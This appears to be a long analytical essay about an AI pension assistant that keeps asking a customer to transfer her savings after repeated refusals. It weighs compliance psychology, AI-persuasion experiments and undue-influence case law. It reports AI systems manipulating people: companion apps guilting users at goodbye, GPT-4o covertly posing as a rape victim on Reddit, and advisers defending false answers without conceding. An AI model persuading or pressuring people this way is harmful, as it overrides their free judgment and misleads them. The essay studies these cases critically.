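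A person's answers also aren't really independent. Marta might refuse the third request because she refused the second and likes to be consistent, or she might dismiss several messages without reading them. Her later refusals would then add little evidence beyond the first. If all seven refusals counted as one, the ratio would be 2.7, and her yes would be decent evidence that she endorses the transfer.

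Adaptive persuasion has the opposite effect. Suppose the assistant gets better at finding each customer's weak points, so that q starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.05 with every attempt, while r stays at 0.6. The table compares this with the original model.

| Request | Yes within this many requests, q fixed | First yes at this request, q fixed | Yes within this many requests, q rising | First yes at this request, q rising |
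|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 0.02 |

When q rises over repeated requests, a first yes as early as the third request is evidence that the customer does not want the fund. After eight requests, 93% of the customers who do not want it have agreed, compared with 57% when q was fixed, so the manager's information is almost useless for judging who wants it.

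A skilled persuader might also raise r by helping people who like the fund get round to saying so. But r cannot exceed 1, so once q reaches 0.45, as it does by the eighth attempt here, the ratio for a single yes cannot exceed about 2.2. If a persuader could get a yes from anyone, a yes would be no evidence of endorsement. Experiments with AI persuaders can help show how fast q rises in practice.

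### Asking people twice

The model predicts that if people differ in how willing they are, a smaller share will agree to an ordinary request the second time, because those who refuse once are on average less willing. When half the customers endorse the fund, 35% agree to the first request, but only 25% of the refusers agree to the second.

*Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Newark, Flynn and Bohns, 2014) tested something close to this. Nineteen Stanford students approached 285 strangers on campus and asked each to fill in a one-page questionnaire. Whether the stranger agreed or refused, the student then asked them to post a letter at a post office at most 50 yards out of their way. People in an earlier online survey had rated the two favours as about equally large.

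The students predicted that 34% of the strangers would agree to the questionnaire, and that 18% of those who refused it would then agree to post the letter. About as many agreed to the questionnaire as predicted (33%), but 43% of those who refused it agreed to post the letter.

The students took a refusal as a sign that the person was unhelpful, and a similar assumption is built into the model. Newark and colleagues think the students overlooked how uncomfortable it is to refuse somebody twice. If so, refusing once can make a person more likely to say yes to the next request without making them any keener on what the asker wants. A late yes would then be weaker evidence of endorsement than a model with independent answers implies.

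But the evidence for this explanation is mixed. In one of the questionnaire studies, people imagined having either agreed or refused to put someone up for a weekend. Those who imagined refusing expected to feel more uncomfortable about also refusing to help the same person move house (4.8 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale). In another, people who recalled refusing a favour expected less discomfort from refusing the next one than people who recalled granting one. The street experiment also had no group who heard only the request about the letter, and many people who won't stop for a questionnaire might have posted a letter anyway.

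The two favours also differed from each other, whereas Marta's assistant asked for the same thing eight times. Newark and colleagues point out that repeating virtually the same request may seem rude, which would make it easier to refuse.

#### Coming down from a bigger request

The evidence is firmer for what psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique, in which a person turns down a large request and is then asked for something smaller. In *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975) asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Some of the students had first refused to volunteer at a detention centre every week for at least two years. Of these, 54% agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 33% of students who were asked only about the zoo trip.

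Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment with 410 people on a German campus and got very similar results. This time 51% agreed to the zoo request after refusing the large one, compared with 38% of those who heard only the zoo request.

Both experiments also included a group who first heard a different request of about the same size as the zoo trip. In this group, 33% agreed to the trip in 1975, and 30% in the replication. So people who heard an equal-sized request first were no more likely to agree to the trip than those asked only about the trip, which seems at odds with the rise that Newark and colleagues found. The results may differ because the studies asked for different favours.

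Genschow and colleagues think their results support the original explanation, that people feel they should answer a concession with one of their own. When the asker comes down from two years to two hours, agreeing seems only fair. This complicates variant B of Marta's case, in which the company cuts the fund's fees. The cut gives her a real reason to agree, but it also looks like a concession, so she may feel obliged to agree in return. Without changing the product, an assistant could produce the same feeling by asking for all her savings first and then for a quarter of them.

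The effect may not last long. In another early field experiment, people who had refused a large request were more likely to agree to a moderate one if it came immediately, but if it came seven to ten days later, they tended to refuse again. If that holds generally, a sense of owing a concession better explains a yes given minutes after a refusal than one given a week later.

An asker can also use the foot-in-the-door technique, starting with a small request and working up to a larger one. Marta might let the assistant draw up a forecast and then find it harder to turn down the transfer. Freedman and Fraser reported the effect in 1966, but it has proved less dependable than door-in-the-face. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine, found that in 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but failed in Poland. It also reports that no later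 study found an effect as large as the original. An early small yes is therefore little more than a reason to look more carefully at a later large one.

### How hard it is to refuse

In the model, q is the chance that someone says yes to something they do not want. There is good evidence that outsiders greatly underestimate this chance.

Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, randomly divided students in a laboratory into two groups. An experimenter asked 103 of them to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room "to check for some things". The other 100 only imagined this request; 28% of them said they would hand over the phone, and 14% thought a reasonable person would. Of the 103 who were asked, 100 handed over their phones, 56 of them without hesitating.

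The students who faced the request also felt less free to refuse it than the others expected to feel (3.3 versus 4.1 on a seven-point scale). In a second experiment, the experimenter told people they could say no, but this did not significantly reduce the number who agreed or make them feel freer.

The gap between how many people expect to comply with a request and how many do has held up well. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) found that 27% of people predicted they would allow a search, but 92% allowed it. The gap was similar for searches of bags and in a more representative sample, and it persisted when people were paid for accurate predictions.

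Suppose, as a rough guess, that 28% of the students in the phone experiment didn't mind handing over their phones, the same share as said they would do it. Even if all of those students agreed when asked, about 96% of the students who did mind must have agreed too. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.04, so a yes is almost no evidence that the student was happy with the search. But an observer who relied on the predictions would think that hardly anyone who minded would agree, and would treat each yes as much stronger evidence than it is.

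That calculation may be unfair to the students, some of whom may have found the request acceptable once a real and apparently trustworthy person made it. The setting was also very different from Marta's. She is typing to a program, with no experimenter present, and she has already refused seven times, which nobody in the phone study had to do. The result about observers carries over best. A manager at the pension company who reads the log and thinks "she could simply have said no" is making a judgment that people tend to get wrong.

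It may help to tell people how to refuse, as well as that they can. *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* tested this in an experiment with 174 people. Those given words for refusing felt somewhat freer than those only told they could refuse (4.7 against 4.3). Fewer of them agreed (70% against 80%), but in a group that small the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Does willpower run out?

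One popular explanation of why persistence works is that each refusal uses up some willpower, until the person has none left. Psychologists call the general idea "ego depletion". According to the theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just used self-control do worse at the next task that needs it.

Research over the past decade has cast doubt on the theory. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested it on 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Some participants did a task meant to require self-control, such as writing a story without using the letters A or N, while others did an easier version. Everyone then worked on either puzzles, most of which were secretly unsolvable, or questions that required careful estimates, such as how many seeds are in a watermelon.

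The two groups' results differed by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of roughly the size that earlier work suggested. Vohs and colleagues had excluded 30% of the participants under rules they set in advance. With everyone included, the difference was 0.08, which was significant but still tiny. Hagger and colleagues' 2016 paper, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, had already found a difference of only 0.04 among 2,141 people.

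But those tasks lasted only a few minutes, and longer ones seem to have more effect. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task that required them to look away from targets they would naturally look towards. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, this worsened their performance on a later test of self-restraint by 0.31 to 0.35 standard deviations. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review of the field, calls the effect's replicability "well established". That may be right for long tasks, but it is hard to accept for short ones.

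None of these experiments tested whether people later agree to things they have refused. They still make it unlikely that Marta ran out of willpower, since each refusal took a minute or two and she had three weeks to recover. That explanation is more plausible when an assistant argues with someone for an hour without a break.

Vohs and colleagues also found that the harder tasks left people more tired and frustrated, although they then performed about as well as everyone else. Marta could likewise be fed up with the assistant and still be thinking clearly. If she gave in, it's more likely that she expected more messages, or disliked refusing, and decided that agreeing was easier. Someone "worn down" in this sense agrees in order to end the requests, while her judgment of the proposal stays the same.

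### Convinced or worn down?

The model does not yet include the customer who would best support the assistant's case. She did not endorse the fund at the start, but now she does because one of the messages gave her a reason she found good.

A customer who was convinced can leave the same log as one who was worn down. Suppose each message has a 0.1 chance of convincing a customer who is still unconvinced, and that she says yes as soon as it does. The probability that her first yes comes at request k is 0.9^(k − 1) × 0.1. The probability is the same for a customer who never comes to like the fund but has a 0.1 chance of giving in at each request. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore 1 at every request, and the company cannot tell them apart by when they say yes. Different rates would give a different ratio, but the company would have to know those rates already, and it cannot learn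 them by counting yeses when the log doesn't show which kind of customer gave each one.

This changes what the auditor can conclude from her 0.02. If the model is even roughly right, a yes at the eighth request is strong evidence that Marta did not want the transfer at first, but it is no evidence that she hasn't come to want it since.

Reading the messages helps a little. The eighth repetition of a single argument, as in variant A, is unlikely to have convinced her, and if she says yes straight after the fee cut in variant B, the cut is an obvious explanation. But an assistant that adapts to her replies gives a new argument every time, so the log always contains one that might have convinced her, which makes an innocent explanation easy to find even if it isn't true.

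To learn more, someone has to ask Marta what changed her mind. "I thought I couldn't get the money out in a hurry, and it turns out I can" is a good answer, particularly if she raised that worry when she refused, but "It seemed easier" is not. This test is imperfect, because a worn-down person can repeat the assistant's last message, and some people with good reasons are bad at explaining them. It is harder to parrot an answer to a follow-up question, such as whether she would still want the transfer if withdrawals turned out to be slow. If the quick withdrawals really convinced her, she should hesitate.

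The other test is whether she would say yes again later, without any prompting. A person who agreed because of a reason still has the reason a week afterwards. A person who agreed to get some peace has had her peace, and has no further motive to agree. If 80% of convinced people and 20% of worn-down people would repeat their yes, a repeated yes carries a ratio of 4 in favour of conviction, where the log alone gave 1. (These figures are again invented.)

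People often face a version of this test in ordinary life, because after agreeing to something they usually have to go and do it. Feeley, Anker and Aloe pooled the results of door-in-the-face experiments and found that the technique is good at getting people to say they will give money but much worse at getting them to hand it over, according to the University at Buffalo. Marta doesn't have to take that second step because the company moves the money itself, so a half-hearted yes has the same effect as an enthusiastic one.

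The second test works only if the assistant stops arguing in the meantime. Marta also has to know that a no will end the matter, since the prospect of more messages may have produced her first yes. Silence has to count as a no, because if the transfer goes ahead unless she objects, her failure to object may show only that she hasn't opened the message. Delayed confirmation could also serve as a remedy, but even as a test it may produce a result that the company dislikes. Marta might explain clearly what convinced her on the day and still decline to confirm a week later. In that case she was probably not worn down, but she doesn't endorse the transfer now.

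## How far AI now out-persuades people

How much weight a late yes deserves depends on how easily the asker can get a yes from someone unwilling, and the calculations about Marta used a guess for this. Experiments on AI persuasion can replace some of the guesswork. Most of them measure how far a single conversation moves someone's opinion, so they are a good guide to the capability gap between Marta and her assistant but don't show much about what happens when the assistant asks again after she says no.

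### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on the gap between AI and human persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a set of four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human persuader or an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how much more their participants agreed with the position afterwards than the control group did.

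The human persuaders were well placed to succeed. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The third group were the top performers in a persuasion tournament among 1,154 ordinary people.

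| Human persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Even the best human persuader in the first two experiments was less persuasive than the average AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and the largest was 9.9 points, compared with an AI average of 13.9.

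Marta starts out opposed to the transfer, so the most relevant result is for people who initially opposed the position. After talking to an AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The 48% figure is not the chance that Marta says yes to any one request. The participants were rating an opinion, which committed them to nothing. People who hold out after the first conversation are also probably harder to persuade than those who didn't, so later conversations would probably win over a smaller share. If each conversation instead independently won over 48% of the remaining opponents, more than 99% would have given in after eight.

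Participants gave their ratings after the conversation had ended, so they had no need to give a higher one just to make the persuasion stop. The people who changed sides were therefore probably convinced, at least for the moment, rather than worn down. If Marta's assistant is as persuasive as these models, it is more believable that her eighth answer reflects a real change of mind.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who did gave larger amounts.

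In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to real donations. That seems right, and the objection is even stronger for decisions about retirement savings. Still, the experiment does show that the AI's advantage extends beyond questionnaire answers.

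### Why the AI won

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap. They first coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions, in which the debaters practised against the AI, studied which of their own conversations had worked, and looked up what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters' effect rose by about one point, which could easily be chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

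This is strong evidence that the advantage comes from volume and speed, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the slow or the fast AI. How the extra words contribute is less clear. The fast AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the slow one about 12. Across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, but the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. These are correlations between group averages, so they can't prove that adding a claim makes the AI more persuasive.

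Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which their data cannot separate:

- Each claim may persuade a little.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing.
- People may treat the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

Whether this counts as rational persuasion depends on which explanation is correct. Under the first two, people respond to reasons. Under the third, they use a mental shortcut, and exploiting it brings an assistant closer to manipulating them, even if every claim it makes is true.

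If the second explanation is right, retries work the same way as long messages. An assistant that opens with a different argument each time goes through the same list more slowly. At 37 claims per conversation, eight conversations would put nearly 300 claims in front of Marta. She would have days to think about them, though, while participants in the experiments had a few minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the AI's long, rapid messages gave people less opportunity to argue back.

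Marta's assistant says nothing false, but a company would have to work to build an assistant like that. Participants were very poor at noticing inaccuracy, and whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were wrong. A year earlier, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had tested 19 models on 76,977 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A company that rewards its assistant only for sales should expect it to make some false statements.

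#### How much does adapting help?

The 2025 experiments are also the best available test of adaptive persuasion, and their results are less alarming than one might expect. A conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message on the same issue. This fits the idea that replying to objections helps, but a conversation also contains more material, so adaptation may explain only part of the difference.

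Telling the model about the person added very little, at most one point by any method. Some models received the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it, which is close to what Marta's assistant learns when she refuses. Others were trained on personal details such as age and party. The comparison slightly understates the effect of personalisation, because a model without this information could still learn a person's reasons during the conversation.

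In another test, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would shift the person's opinion, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuader generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. So an assistant becomes somewhat more persuasive by fitting its arguments to Marta's answers, though apparently less so than by having a lot to say.

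*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with an AI shifted people's opinions even when nobody had told it to persuade them.

### How long the change lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in their four experiments. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same positions again, a median of 10 months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

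The effect on giving was even less durable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received another £1 and again chose how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month. In the later experiments, about 14% remained after ten months, whereas almost none would have if the effect had kept shrinking at the rate seen in the first month. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of the change disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

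This complicates the test of asking Marta again a week later. These results suggest that people who agree for a good reason often find it less convincing later. So the test would catch people who were sincerely but briefly convinced, as well as people who were worn down. Catching the briefly convinced may be just as important when the decision is whether to move someone's pension, because the transfer is made when their support is strongest and stays in effect after most of it has faded.

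Because the effect fades, a persistent asker also has a reason to return quickly. Marta's eight requests come about three days apart, so each probably arrives before the effect of the last has worn off. No one yet knows whether the effects then add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future experiments.

### A persuader that doesn't concede

People who argue for a living usually stop when they aren't persuading anyone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often persuaders give up their position. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the adviser which answer to defend, sometimes the wrong one. In one experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5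 or another participant.

The human advisers conceded in 39 of their 614 conversations, and GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702. Participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer 65% of the time.

The zero concession rate is partly due to the experiment's design, because Jones and colleagues had already dropped the questions that produced the most concessions. On the remaining questions, an older model, GPT-4.5, had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer. Newer models may be better at following instructions, so the result is better evidence that an AI will keep arguing when told to than that it will do so unprompted.

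The human concessions don't show that people tire, either. In 41% of them, the adviser gave up in the first message, presumably because they didn't believe the position they had to defend. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that human persuaders were as effective at the end of several consecutive conversations as at the beginning. Stamina therefore makes little difference over an hour or two; the AI's advantage is that it can continue for weeks.

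#### Arguing back

People also seem to resist persuasion less when they think it comes from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued less and changed their minds more.

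Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI cannot be persuaded. Many people thought that a chatbot has no real opinions, or that its position is fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. GPT-5 never conceded in the 702 conversations, which suggests they were mostly right. But arguing back also reminds people of their own reasons, and those who stop because it seems pointless lose that protection. Marta knows that her assistant is a program, so she might well stop explaining why she doesn't want the fund and become easier to convince.

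The topics in these experiments were trivial, and people may resist persuasion about their savings more than about their exercise routine. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were more confident in their first answer were consistently harder to persuade.

#### Does more conversation mean more persuasion?

One table in the calculations about Marta's log assumed that an adaptive assistant gets steadily better at extracting a yes from unwilling customers. Little evidence supports this so far. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked both sides of long discussions between people and language models and found that changes of position became rarer as a conversation went on. After about 20 turns, most people kept the position they had. Jones and colleagues found that longer conversations were no more persuasive than shorter ones, and in one experiment slightly less so.

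Both findings are open to the same doubt, because people who are easy to persuade change their minds early, leaving the stubborn ones still arguing at turn 20. An assistant could therefore be getting better at persuading each person even while its success rate stayed flat or fell.

Studies that follow the same people for weeks are more relevant, but few exist. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people repeatedly discussed possible misinformation with an AI over a month. Signs of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. The AI was meant to help them spot false stories, so some of the increase may be a sensible response to good advice.

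People have good reason to trust an adviser with a record of being right, if they can check the record. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, participants relied less on an AI that had misled them. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong on all of the first four questions was about as persuasive on the fifth as one that had been right every time. Marta has no such feedback, because she won't know for years whether the assistant was right about the fund. Her long acquaintance with it therefore gives her little basis for trusting or distrusting its eighth argument.

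*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to Marta's timetable. The researchers had 770 Italian adults talk to the same AI model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. After each session, they recorded how far participants' opinions had moved and how firmly they held to their original arguments. They published the 3,080 conversations as a dataset, which could show whether later conversations build on earlier ones.

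Even so, the study cannot show what happens to someone who wants the subject dropped. The website encouraged participants to challenge the AI, and the AI had hidden instructions never to let them change the subject. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four sessions. People who had had enough could leave, and their answers to a fifth or sixth request would be the most informative.

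### Asking again after a no

Very few experiments test how an AI's repeated attempts at persuasion affect a person who has explicitly refused. The closest evidence comes from two studies in which the software continues after the user declines something.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined 2,550 conversations about suicidal thoughts in which one of 17 chatbots recommended outside help and the user declined, as many as ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always continued through the tenth. Across all the chatbots, 27% of conversations still included a referral after ten refusals.

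Persistence may be the right policy here, since the chatbot has nothing to sell and the person may die, so the results don't count against the chatbots that kept asking. The results do show that persistence varies greatly between current systems and that the technology doesn't determine it. The study measured what the chatbots did, not whether asking ten times persuades anyone to seek help.

The second study, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), examined how commercial companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In each test, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges with one of six popular apps, and then said it was leaving. The app replied with an emotional tactic in 37% of 1,200 farewells. Some replies used guilt ("You're leaving already?"), and others hinted at something the user would miss.

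De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults in simulated chats. Some tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger at the attempt to keep them, not because they were enjoying themselves.

When someone says goodbye, as when they refuse a request, they have made a decision that the software tries to reverse. But people who keep typing haven't necessarily changed their minds about leaving, since they may be staying only to complain. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would abandon the app. A company that counts minutes of use could still see the extra time as success in the short run, and a company that counts yeses could make a similar mistake.

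Neither study measures how much more likely an unwilling person is to say yes to the eighth request than to the first, which is the number that matters most for Marta. Nobody has established whether people's discomfort at refusing twice helps an AI get a yes, as it sometimes seems to help human askers.

### Does it work outside the laboratory?

A growing group of sceptics accept the experimental results but doubt that they matter much. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. Campaigns have to find people and keep them reading, while researchers pay participants to sit through the argument. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful but much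 smaller than the laboratory results might suggest.

Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a persuader better than any human, its effects should be visible by now. He thinks they aren't. His short explanation is that AIs can out-debate people but "can't make you listen". Linch reaches a milder conclusion, placing current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and capturing attention. He gives the lack of visible real-world effects more weight than the experiments.

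Hackenburg and colleagues concede that a 14-minute conversation is hard to arrange outside a paid survey. They also note that their persuaders and participants were strangers, so an AI might not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts.

In the one good field experiment on AI that repeatedly asks people for something they don't want to give, the AI did worse than humans. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both human and AI callers to chase late payments. For a random sample of debts, either AI or humans made the calls for the first few days, and then humans took over all of them. By the fifth day of lateness, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers. Most, but not all, of the gap closed once humans took over, and borrowers whom the AI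 had called first were slightly more likely to pay late in each of the following 12 months.

Choi and colleagues suspect that people don't feel bound by a promise to a machine. In the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a human caller, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. Human callers also phoned nearly one more time per day, so greater persistence may explain part of their overall advantage.

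This study used an AI from about 2021, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do. But it raises a possibility that newer experiments miss because they rarely give people a reason to resent the asker. Choi and colleagues also cite an earlier study of calls offering loan renewals, in which AI callers did as well as skilled salespeople unless they disclosed at the start that they were AIs, which cut their success rate by 80%. Tomaino's participants, by contrast, were more open to persuasion when they thought they were talking to an AI. This may be because people can hang up on a sales call, whereas Tomaino's participants had agreed to have a discussion. If so, knowing that the asker is an AI makes people quicker to leave but easier to persuade if they stay.

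Some field evidence points the other way. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post arguments on a Reddit forum called ChangeMyView. It was better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users. But GPT-4o also lied freely, for example by posing as a rape victim, and people post on that forum to have their views challenged. Those people are more like the Marta of variant C, who asked for arguments, than the Marta who refused.

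The sceptics are probably right about strangers on the internet, but their argument is much weaker for an assistant that a person already uses. Marta's pension company doesn't have to win her attention if she needs its assistant for her payments. When people ignore a persuader, its obvious response is to send another message, so limited attention may make repeated attempts more common, even if it makes each one less effective.

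A company could test this on its own customers by having its assistant stop after the first refusal for a random half of them and keep asking the rest. Some months later, it could ask everyone who agreed whether they still wanted what they had agreed to. If people regretted most of the extra agreements in the second group, the repeated requests would have produced agreement without endorsement.

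## Undue influence: when courts set a yes aside

In a dispute over a will, nobody can go back to the person who signed it and ask whether she still wants what she agreed to. Judges have had to find other ways to tell a free decision from one that somebody forced out of her. The doctrine they use, undue influence, also covers gifts and contracts. (Research ethics uses the phrase in a wider sense, which can include payments too generous to refuse.)

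### Persuading and overpowering

English judges still quote *Hall v Hall*, an 1868 case in which Sir James Wilde told a jury how far someone may go to get a place in another person's will. He said that persuasion and appeals to affection, gratitude or pity are lawful, but pressure is unlawful if it overpowers the will-maker's volition "without convincing the judgment". His examples included a moral command that the will-maker obeys "for the sake of peace and quiet", and importunity, or insistent asking, that they lack the courage to resist. Importunity can amount to undue influence even if nobody uses or threatens force.

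On this test, Marta's yes stands if one of the assistant's arguments convinced her. That could be true in her original case and probably is in variant B, where the company cuts the fund's fees. It is harder to believe in variant A, where the assistant repeated one argument eight times. In variant C she had asked the assistant to challenge her, so a court would be reluctant to find that it drove her to agree. But Wilde's test depends on what the pressure did to her, not on whether she has a complaint about it, so pressure she invited could in principle still overpower her.

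Variant D, where she agrees only to end the conversations, closely fits Wilde's description. It may still not count as undue influence under his test, because the pressure must be strong enough to overbear the free play of her judgment or wishes. Like Millum's rule about threats, Wilde's test leaves people responsible for giving in to pressure they could have resisted.

How much pressure a person can resist depends on their condition. In *Wingrove v Wingrove* (1885), which the Court of Appeal quoted in *Rea v Rea* (2024), Sir James Hannen told a jury that undue influence over a will means coercion. A coerced person would say, if he could, "this is not my wish, but I must do it". Coercion could be violent, he said, but near the end of someone's life, merely talking to him may "so fatigue the brain" that he agrees to anything "for quietness' sake".

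Hannen added that someone must have used their power to overbear the will-maker, and that using it must have produced the will. Showing that they had the power isn't enough. By that rule, the capability gap between Marta and her assistant doesn't by itself prove undue influence. Someone must also show that the assistant used that advantage to overbear her and that this produced her yes.

### Who has to prove it

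Anna Rea was 85, used a wheelchair, and depended on her daughter Rita, who had lived with her and looked after her since 2009. In December 2015 Anna signed a will that left the house to Rita. Her previous will, from 1986, had divided everything equally among her four children. After Anna died, her three sons argued that Rita had pressured her into changing her will.

At a retrial in 2023, the judge agreed with the sons. He gave eight reasons, including Anna's frailty and dependence, Rita's forceful personality, the timing of the new will, and the fact that neither woman had told the sons about it. He also found that Rita had given untruthful evidence about how the will came about.

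The Court of Appeal overturned his decision in February 2024 and upheld the will. A person who alleges undue influence must prove that it is more probable than any other explanation. Courts also commonly start by assuming that undue influence is unlikely, because people who hope to inherit are more likely to rely on affection, gratitude or persuasion than on coercion.

The evidence against Rita fell well short of this. Two of the sons had stopped helping with Anna's care days before she gave instructions for the will, so she had an obvious reason to favour her daughter. Anna explained her reasons to her doctor when Rita wasn't there. She turned down several of Rita's suggestions and revised the will at a meeting that Rita didn't attend. Rita's untruthful evidence might have been an attempt to hide that she had encouraged her mother, but such encouragement would have been lawful.

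Marta would struggle under this rule. Her log is equally consistent with a customer who was convinced and one who was worn down, so she hasn't shown that undue influence is the more probable explanation. Unlike Anna, she can testify that she only wanted the messages to stop. But if the fund has lost money in the meantime, a court may wonder whether she thought of this explanation only after the loss.

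However, the assumption that undue influence is unlikely suits families better than it suits sales software. The judges in Rea's case quoted Baroness Hale's remark that an animal in Regent's Park is probably a dog, unless it is next to the lions' enclosure and the door is open. Similarly, a court that knows a company set its assistant to keep asking after seven refusals has less reason to assume that nothing improper happened. The court also has better evidence than usual, because Marta's log contains every message the assistant sent, while people who pressure a relative over a will tend to do it in private. Only the effect of the messages on her still needs to be proved.

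### When the other side has to explain

For gifts and contracts, English law gives the complainant more help. The main authority is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords dealt with eight appeals involving wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. The UK Supreme Court returned to the subject in June 2025, in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*, but *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) still lists *Etridge* among the most prominent cases.

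Lord Nicholls explained there that undue influence can consist of overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat, or of abusing a relationship. When someone abuses a relationship, there may be no particular threat or demand to point to, so the court can infer undue influence in four steps:

1. The complainant shows that she trusted the other party with her affairs, or that he had gained ascendancy over her.
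2. She shows that the transaction calls for an explanation.
3. The court infers undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it.
4. He can try to rebut the inference by showing that she decided freely, often with evidence that she took independent advice.

In some relationships, such as those between parent and child, solicitor and client, or doctor and patient, courts presume that one person had influence over the other and don't allow anyone to dispute it. In other relationships, the person who claims to have been influenced must prove that they placed their trust in the other party. A bank's customer will not normally be able to prove this about the bank, but in exceptional cases may.

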